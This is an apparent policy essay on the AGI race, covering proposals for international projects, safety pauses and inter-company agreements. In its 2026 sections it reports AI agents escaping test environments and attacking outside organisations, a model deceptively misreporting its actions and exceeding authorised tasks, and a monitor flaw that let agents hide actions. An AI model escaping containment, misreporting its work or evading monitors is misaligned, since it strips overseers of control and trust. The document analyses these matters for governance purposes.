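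The models disagree most about whether better knowledge of the shared danger would change developers' behavior. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can decide the outcome, because firms that think the risk is low will race, while firms that know it is high can restrain each other. Tan expects even a disaster to change nothing. All these models assume that the players agree about how dangerous AGI is, but real developers don't. In the payoff table, a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% will race whatever its rival does. A rival who puts it at 50% would prefer to hold back if the first developer did too, but races because the first developer will. Evidence that persuades only the developer who is already more worried will therefore leave both racing.

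## A single global project

A single global project would end the race if every state and company able to build AGI belonged to it and owned a share of the result, because no member would then gain by cutting back on safety to finish first. As Gan's model suggests, members would still lose something by waiting, but far less than competitors do.

The project could still build something dangerous. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a Foresight Institute workshop, Duettmann (2017) distinguishes *state risks*, which last as long as a dangerous situation does, from *transition risks*, which arise only in moving out of it. The acute risk period poses a state risk. A single project would end that period. It would still take on a transition risk whenever it trained or released a more powerful system, but it could choose when to do so.

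### What the project would need

One of the most concrete plans is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Its author describes the plan as a work in progress, supports an international project only tentatively, and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The founding states have to include enough of the countries that could build AGI or stop others from building it. Forethought suggests nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. A group of democracies would first form a coalition to bargain with Washington together. They could offer money, researchers and first claim on scarce chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment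 or sell it to China. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes it easier for China to join later. China would be invited to join, but not as a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to give it that status.

The founders would then need control of chips and data centres, since they could not enforce a ban on rival projects while anyone could buy the hardware for one. In the draft treaty, the right to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding states. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres, so that the United States could not simply take them over once AGI existed. A government with physical control of the data centres could still try to disable the switches first.

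Members would also have to give up rival efforts. They could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to confirm that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could change this limit as training methods improved. It would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts that because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop and start without losing its lead, but the trade makes sense only if the project does stop when it needs to.

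A trained model consists of numbers called *weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief could then build on the project's work without taking its precautions. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The data centres would still need strong protection, because a model normally has to be decrypted somewhere to be used.

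Someone must also decide whether each new training run goes ahead. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting limits on the values it learns, for example to keep it from being loyal to one country or person. Forethought does not list starting a training run as a major decision. Members would need a two-thirds vote to adopt a general policy on scaling up, but the United States could presumably approve any run that complied with it alone.

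The United States could also satisfy the two-thirds rule on its own. It would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15%, and states in good standing 10%, while later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies that invest would get no votes, so if only companies buy that 23%, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It would then need only the separate consent of the founders, a condition the draft treaty leaves out. Adding the condition would be easy, but the voting check on American power would depend on it.

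Finally, the project needs a rule for sharing benefits and power. Investors would receive profits in proportion to their stakes. A state outside the project would be in *good standing* if it verifiably trained no large models without permission and attacked no member. These states would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside states not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

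This is a good offer for a small country, but China would get only about 0.9% of the equity if every country qualified, far below the roughly 45% that the second player needs in Tan's example. China could buy a bigger stake, but only 23% is left for sale. Under Forethought's plan, the project would therefore have to hold back its most important rival mainly by denying it chips and outspending it.

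### The main designs

Other designs differ mostly in who controls the project and what happens to everybody else's.

| Design | Who would control it | What would happen to rival projects |
|---|---|---|
| UN-led project | UN member states, through a treaty body | A treaty would ban or regulate them everywhere |
| Coalition of democracies | Founding states, with 52% of the equity in American hands | Members would give them up; other states that persisted would lose AI trade |
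| CERN-like laboratory | Member states and their scientists | They could continue |
| Exclusive consortium | All signatory states jointly | Signatories would ban them |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | They could continue, and their backers could buy shares |
| US national project | The US government | The government would absorb them at home and try to outpace them abroad |

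A UN-led project would have the best claim to represent everyone. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a Benevolent AGI Treaty under the UN, with a global task force to monitor research and enforce safety rules. *A Global AGI Agency* proposes an agency sponsored jointly by the UN and the IEEE, an engineers' association, with a coalition of governments and companies taking part. It acknowledges that international cooperation would be hard to secure and that the agency could centralise power. Forethought thinks a UN project would be more likely than a coalition of democracies to include China, but less feasible, because it would need more concessions to authoritarian states and could get stuck in the Security Council. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on great-power coordination from Foresight's 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warn that resolutions have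 no force unless a body can decide efficiently and its members have enough reason to obey.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money and scientists from many countries. A similar laboratory for AI would be easier to set up than a monopoly, since no existing project would have to close. But CERN never needed a ban on rivals, because discovering a particle first brings little commercial or military advantage. Duettmann and colleagues thought that a "CERN for AI" could encourage cooperation but might not overcome the strong incentives to compete. If its members kept their own projects, the laboratory would add another developer to the race.

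Forethought objects to CERN and the Manhattan Project as models for an AGI project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. It prefers Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global communications satellite system. Forethought reasons that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, so the United States could run the project day to day without much bureaucracy. It argues that such a project looks unusually feasible and would still be much less likely to end in catastrophe than a US-only one. Like Intelsat, the project would start under interim terms, and permanent ones would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

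The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two networks could coexist without endangering anyone, but a second AGI project would restart the race.

The exclusive consortium comes closest to a single global project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would impose a moratorium on all other advanced AI development and share the benefits among themselves. This would remove the race more completely than the other designs, but only if every state able to build AGI signed. It would therefore need broader agreement than the other designs, and its members would have to give up more.

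Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, took nearly the opposite approach in 2025. Under his *open global investment* model, one or more companies would build AGI within rules set by their host government, and people, institutions and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom intends the model for the near term or an intermediate stage, and does not address whether anyone should build AGI at all. It needs no new international organisation, and it weakens the incentive to race, because someone who owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins. But dividends would do little to reassure a government that fears another country's army. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host government not to change the rules or seize the company as AGI approached, when it would have the most to gain from doing so.

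### The US national project

A US national project could be run much like an international one, with central management, tight security and control of the largest training runs. But it would try to win the race against other states instead of ending it. It would stop American companies from racing one another but give China a stronger reason to race.

The US government might be able to centralise AGI development without nationalising anything. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the government might use the Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

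About 80 people from government, industry and research discussed the idea at the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), panelists doubted that a "Manhattan Project for AI" was feasible and thought it might do harm. The original project was secret, and the government dominated the field, whereas AI research is largely open, international and private. Much of this also counts against an international project, which would have to bring the same companies under one authority. Several panelists also argued that competition between companies was driving the race and that governments were responding to it, so a state project could create the state-led race it was meant to answer. This objection applies mainly to a national project.

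A national project might also be tempted to slow its rivals by force. Duettmann records a suggestion, made at a workshop, that the leader could use its AI to launch cyberattacks on its rivals and gain time for safety work. Other participants thought this could destabilise the whole system, and the group did not agree on whether it would be better or worse than the alternatives.

### Safety features for a centralised project

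Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should start such a project, but asks how to make one less dangerous. Most of the answers would also apply to an international project, especially one whose rules leave individual training runs to its largest member.

The proposal calls for leaders to define in advance the level of risk at which development must stop. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. At formal checkpoints, developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe before the project could continue. This requirement matters because tests can miss dangers.

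The pauses can work only if bad news reaches the people who can order them. Technical teams would report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. They would have to report well before a model became dangerous enough to trigger a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

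Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of a system's permissions. Staff who disagreed with a decision could raise their concern through a protected channel that had to resolve it, not just record it. A surrogate could present the case to keep the staff member anonymous. The law would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking up made a catastrophe less likely. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not be the only ones measuring it.

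These features guard against carelessness and bad information better than they guard against rivalry. If intelligence agencies report that China is three months behind, the board must decide at each checkpoint whether to accept a risk it can only estimate or risk a defeat that is easier to picture. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and prepare for diplomacy with adversaries from the start. Using a decisive lead without violence or provoking retaliation would be "a very fine needle to thread". In an international project, the same board could refuse to proceed with less to lose, provided that the serious competitors had joined.

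### The Baruch Plan

Governments have attempted something like a single project before. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed a way to use atomic energy without an arms race. They thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because a state could use a legal plant to make bombs. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and dangerous plants. It would spread the plants among countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. Any dangerous plant the authority did not own would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended.

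Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once controls were in operation. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal that reversed the order: states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

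Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after giving up those bombs, the United States would have known how to make more. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it had any assurance that others would not build their own. The veto was the Soviet Union's only protection in a UN where the United States could usually count on a majority. Stalin also had a bomb programme under way, with help from spies at Los Alamos, so he could expect to catch up. Historians still dispute how sincerely either government wanted an agreement.

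AGI may be easier to coordinate on than nuclear weapons in one respect, since nobody would have to surrender a finished weapon if states agreed before anyone built it. Duettmann and colleagues argue that it is harder in several others. AGI promises large profits, whereas few governments would find a nuclear attack attractive in itself. Satellites can watch nuclear sites, but dangerous AI work looks much like harmless work. They also worried that AI would become cheap enough for many small groups to pursue AGI. So far, frontier AI has instead become more expensive, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. As long as high costs limit frontier development to a few groups, a single project has a better chance than Duettmann and colleagues expected.

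The dispute over who goes first could easily return. In Forethought's plan, China would stop its largest training runs and join an organisation in which the United States held most of the power and American allies held all the other founding seats. China would have no veto, and the members could declare it to be in bad standing. China might see this much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. A version that China could accept would probably have to give it a veto over some decisions, or let both countries give up their advantages in matching steps.

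### Objections and replies

Whoever controls the only AGI project may be able to control much else. Forethought argues that an international project would spread this power more widely than an American one. It thinks a coalition is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each member would insist on checks for fear of being overpowered by the others, and because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. But Forethought also thinks an international project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would, and this is one of its main reasons for hesitation. The promised checks are also most reliable before AGI exists. Afterwards, a state that had seized the system might no longer need the others' consent, and states outside the project would have only the members' promise to respect their sovereignty.

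If the leaders of a single project misjudge whether a system is safe, no other laboratory can show them a better way. But several projects offer no insurance against an existential catastrophe, because one failure is enough. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe. With three projects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer even if central management doubled its risk to 20%. This calculation overstates the single project's advantage if rival laboratories catch one another's mistakes, and understates it if racing makes them more careless. It also leaves out failures that humanity could survive, such as political abuse or a poor choice of technical approach. Competition gives some protection against those, so a single project would need to fund several research teams and let outsiders examine their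 work.

Negotiations may take longer than building AGI. CERN took about four years to go from a formal proposal in 1950 to a treaty in force. ITER, an international fusion reactor, took 21 years from its proposal in 1985 to a signed agreement. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher in much less time than either of these took. Forethought proposes starting with a small group and an interim agreement, and having the details ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion.

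It is unclear whether such a change would help. Forethought expects a joint project to become more likely once American leaders believe that AI could soon improve itself explosively, because they would accept much larger sacrifices and other countries' threats would become more credible. But Levin and Maas (2020) warn in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that once researchers know roughly how to build AGI, a state could greatly shorten the remaining time with an effort like the Manhattan Project. If governments notice this, their interest in openness and cooperation could shift quite suddenly. The same evidence could therefore persuade the United States either to share AGI or to build it alone. An agreement already in place would make sharing easier, which is a good reason to start negotiating before the evidence is overwhelming.

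Finally, outsiders may keep racing. Forethought relies on rewards, trade bans, chip restrictions and a large lead to prevent this. That combination could work against a country that needs imported chips and has little chance of winning, but it is less convincing against China and does little about a secret project. A trade ban could also increase the enmity that, in *Racing to the Precipice*, cancels the safety benefit of a lead. If a strong rival stays outside, the project becomes the largest competitor in the race, and its members will feel the usual pressure to hurry.

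### Full unification and limited coordination

In the Foresight report on great powers, Duettmann and colleagues think perfect coordination among all individuals, companies and states is unlikely unless someone finds a robust set of incentives to cooperate. Ordinary economic incentives may be too weak compared with the advantages AGI could bring, and not everyone wants to benefit humanity. They recommend starting early with practical problems where less is at stake, so that countries have precedents and institutions to use later. They suggest rules for self-driving cars as a manageable subject for the United States and China. They also propose shared safety benchmarks and a community of experts and officials who trust one another enough to act quickly in a crisis.

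Foresight's *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) summarises a session on working with Chinese developers. Participants recommended cooperation on accidents, misuse and racing, and commitments to share the benefits of AI broadly. Partnerships between laboratories, consortia of companies and universities, and networks of experts could continue this work even when governments were at odds.

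This approach is weak because cooperation on small matters may not carry over to large ones. Duettmann and colleagues concede that people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but that nobody knows whether they would when the stakes are high and they can't learn from mistakes. Cooperating on self-driving cars builds useful trust, but that trust alone won't stop a government from racing if it thinks superintelligence is six months away.

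A single project merges rival developers, so that no competition is left to manage, whereas limited coordination leaves several developers in place and has to change what each gains by racing. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from a world with several competing actors. They argue that humanity will need a global security architecture that keeps these actors stable enough for people to build a world in which they retain meaningful control over their lives alongside AI. A single project would do four things that smaller measures have to do differently.

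A single global project would reduce the reward for being first, because its members would own the result together. If developers remain separate, reducing racing requires that the one that comes second can still expect a tolerable future. For a state, that includes safety from domination by the winner.

Members of a single global project would approve large training runs and operate the data centres together, so they would know whether work had stopped, whereas separate developers see mostly what their rivals choose to release.

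A single global project would bind even those who refuse to cooperate, at least if its members controlled the chips that everyone else needed. Voluntary agreements apply only to those who sign them, and in practice only while the signatories wish to comply. Smaller measures must therefore rely on law, control over supplies, or penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the rules.

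A single global project would also give more time to prepare for AGI, but it has to be enough time for the work needed. Forethought thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time during an explosive period of AI progress could be hugely valuable. On that view, a six-month delay to AGI might be a great success, but it would make almost no difference if alignment takes generations, as MIRI thinks it could.

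## What one developer can do alone

Until developers merge or sign an agreement, a company that wants more time for safety has to slow down alone and lose ground to its competitors. During the acute risk period, a responsible developer has to test its models and guard them against theft. It also has to stop when it finds a danger, which it can do without falling behind only if it has a lead.

### Operational adequacy

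MIRI calls a project that could do all this *operationally adequate*. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a 2017 draft that MIRI released almost unedited, describes the requirements. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show what these requirements involve in practice.

*Trustworthy command* means that the people in control would stop the work when they should, and that their staff would obey. OpenAI has built part of this. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a "control room" can also cut off a model's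 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Command is still inadequate if everyone who can give that order profits from carrying on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states only that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the company's safety decisions, not that it always will.

*Closed research* means ideas that would help others build AGI stay inside a trusted group unless someone decides to release them. A company's research isn't closed if its papers, talks or departing staff regularly show rivals how to catch up. But secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An adequate project would have to let outsiders see its risks while keeping its methods secret.

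*Strong operational security* has to stop spies, including those of powerful states, and now also has to prevent the company's own models from escaping. Outsiders usually learn that a company's security is weak only when it fails. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day, according to the software blog techtrenches.dev. Anthropic later delayed another model partly to protect its weights, which suggests that the company's security was not yet good enough for that model.

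*Commitment to the common good* means that leaders and staff care more about the outcome for everyone than about their company's success. One warning sign is a gap between what a company says in public and what it asks for in private. In October the press revealed that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. One of Anthropic's policy leads had said within days of the first report that the company would revise that part of the draft, so the gap doesn't prove bad faith.

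*Putting alignment first* depends on what MIRI calls a security mindset, the habit of expecting a system to fail in ways nobody has thought of yet. It affects what a company spends and what it does first. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI now writes an explicit safety argument before any run of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding success, if it expects the run to produce a large gain in capability. A company that never changes its schedule in response to safety findings probably isn't putting alignment first.

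*Sufficient resources* include the money, researchers and chips needed to stay at the frontier, and a lead long enough to leave time for safety work. The largest companies have the money, but none has the lead of several years that MIRI thought most designs would need. Investors' money also brings obligations. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

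### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the following months, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back parts of their work.

| Measure | What came before it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
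| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Public release | Still in force in mid-November |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
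| Delay of Anthropic's next model | No incident | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's wait before reuse | No incident | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model |

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks, which gave it time to attack its own research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the model behaved. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

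In September OpenAI stopped more of its work, for a shorter time. On 20 September a model in training exploited an error in the network settings and gained limited internet access, through which it reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and then suspended similar work on all its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported, but did not disclose this until 23 October.

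Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. The containment repairs were done within eleven days, which was hardly enough time to change what the models try to do.

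In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI held back a release rather than training. It had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that persistence is hard to balance against staying within limits.

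OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers but did little to slow research. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company planned to keep refining the underlying system for later versions. Withholding a product while continuing to develop it could also make rivals more suspicious, and Fudenberg and Koh found that such secrecy makes pacing harder.

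Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

Anthropic's next delay was a precaution and affected *pretraining*, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. According to Amodei, no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision. Anthropic may postpone the start again.

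Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Capability research can continue with older models in the meantime, so the wait costs less than 14 days of progress. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, the delay is

14 × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

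The rule would set Anthropic's research back about 2.3 days for a model that speeds it up by 20%, and seven days for one that doubles its speed. The setback grows as AI becomes more useful for building AI, but never exceeds two weeks per model. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants a law requiring one of 60 to 90 days.

### Promises that depend on rivals

All these measures were decisions about a particular moment. Companies have also promised in advance to stop under certain conditions.

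OpenAI made the most far-reaching promise in its 2018 charter. It said that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. Keeping this promise would remove a competitor, which makes the race safer in most of the models.

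OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough, at a time when it would have the most to lose by giving up. The clause also gives no guidance if two careful companies are equally close. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, now say they want many AI companies to succeed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to merge OpenAI's efforts into a competitor's.

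Anthropic's main promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

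That argument has some force, since in Tan's model one player's restraint doesn't lower the risk when the rival goes ahead anyway. But a policy of pausing only with a significant lead works badly if everyone adopts it. At most one developer can have such a lead, and when the leading companies are close together, none does, so nobody would pause however dangerous the models became.

In June Anthropic made another pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. techtrenches.dev called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Anthropic's delay of its next model did not depend on its rivals. However, Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to end the delay, and it could have chosen not to delay at all.

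Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would stop if they had to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that takes control of the future from humanity. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that safe development was impossible. Unless a company states which test result or event would make it stop, nobody can tell when it has broken such a promise. A threshold written down before training would be easier to enforce, even inside the company, because staff could point to it.

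### What a delay costs

Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a company is three months, or about 13 weeks, ahead, and its closest rival continues at full speed. A six-week delay would cut the company's lead to seven weeks, a second would cut it to one week, and a third would put the company five weeks behind. If the rival also delayed by six weeks, the lead would still be 13 weeks. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would use about 12% of a three-month lead.

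The real loss may be smaller, because a company can improve its data and methods while it waits, and then train a better model. But it may be larger if each new model speeds up the research that produces the next, because a company that trains its model six weeks late also starts using it for research six weeks late, while its rival's research is already accelerating.

Holding back a finished model can set a developer back more than starting one late. Amodei has said Anthropic kept Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Safety work also takes engineers away from products. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to secure its systems. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but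 doesn't say by how much.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's latest delay has cost it much so far. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of the delay's effect. Any sales lost to the model's late release would come later.

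### Whether outsiders can confirm it

Outsiders can easily confirm that a developer has shelved a product, since customers never receive it, but a pause in training is much harder to see and matters more for the race. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next pretraining run or will see when the run starts.

The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which mentioned a recent decision to postpone the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes the company delayed something. The stated reason was to protect the weights from theft, but outsiders can't check the motive. A company could present an ordinary delay, caused by late chips or unfinished data, as a safety measure.

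The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt. Its critics have found no commitment to record which projects use the new model, or to publish that record. A researcher who uses the model to build a better training environment could honestly describe the work as either alignment or capability research.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its repairs, but outsiders have confirmed few of them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after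 security overhaul* (2026).

In November OpenAI also published figures showing how its models had improved over time on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It hoped to help establish a common measure of progress. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot reproduce them.

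### Whether others follow

Even a short delay by one company may be worthwhile if its restraint spreads to rivals. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can create similar pressure.

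He acknowledges that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this makes the strategy a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence while persuading them to adopt safety standards that he considers badly inadequate. Amodei himself says Anthropic could have some of the same influence from second place.

Judging by 2026, companies seem readier to copy a practice than to give up time, as the models of racing would predict. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which reduces secrecy somewhat but slows development little. It is less clear that the pauses spread, since OpenAI stopped work in response to its own incidents, not Anthropic's pause. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay, OpenAI published its own proposals but did not promise a matching delay.

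None of this shows that a rival used the pauses to overtake. The pauses were short, and a six-week delay that ends in January could not have changed the order of the companies by December. In Gan's model, the other labs slow down somewhat if one does, because the contest becomes less intense. A real rival might instead speed up if it saw a chance to take customers or researchers. It might also never learn that the leader had slowed down.

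Altman argued in September that companies should start pacing themselves without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said in August that laboratories and countries needed tools to coordinate such pacing. By the end of November, OpenAI was complaining that it increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Those labs have the same difficulty with OpenAI, which told no one about its September pause until three weeks after it had ended.

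## Agreements between competing companies

An agreement would give each company a promise from its rivals, so OpenAI, for instance, would no longer have to guess what standards other labs follow. It would also make caution easier, because a company that delays by six weeks does not fall behind if every close rival accepts the same delay. The companies would first have to settle which activity to limit, what starts and ends the limit, who checks compliance, and what happens when a member leaves.

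### What the companies would have to agree on

The law firm Holland & Knight names three things that companies could limit under Amodei's proposal: the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on training compute is the easiest to write down because it is a number. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed cap becomes less effective every year. A limit on using AI for AI research would directly target recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to define. Anthropic's 14-day wait already has this problem, since researchers can use the same model for both safety and capability work.

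Members could instead tie the limit to what a model can do. In Holland & Knight's example of a capability checkpoint, a developer whose model can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate would need specified alignment certifications before developing the model further or deploying it. The agreement would depend on accurate tests, because test results would both start and end the limit. Evaluators can measure a model's capabilities better than they can show that it is aligned. A maximum waiting time would prevent a deadlock if no model could pass, but it would also let developers proceed with uncertified models.

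A checkpoint need not change the order of the companies. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of the next developer and certification takes two months. Each company waits two months after reaching the threshold, so the leader is three months ahead again once both have passed. Only a company outside the agreement gains ground, because it doesn't have to wait.

Evaluators embedded in each company could check whether it was complying with the agreement and tell the other companies the result without revealing how its models work. This would protect trade secrets and give antitrust authorities less to object to.

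Members also need a rule for what happens when a company leaves. The simplest rule is to release everyone else from the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back partly because it expects its rivals to race as soon as they notice that it has started, so this rule makes leaving less attractive. But it also lets a single departure restart the whole race. A notice period of perhaps 90 days would keep the departing company from getting a head start. However, a company that cheats in secret gives no notice, and the others might have no legal remedy, because courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law.

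### When one refusal is enough

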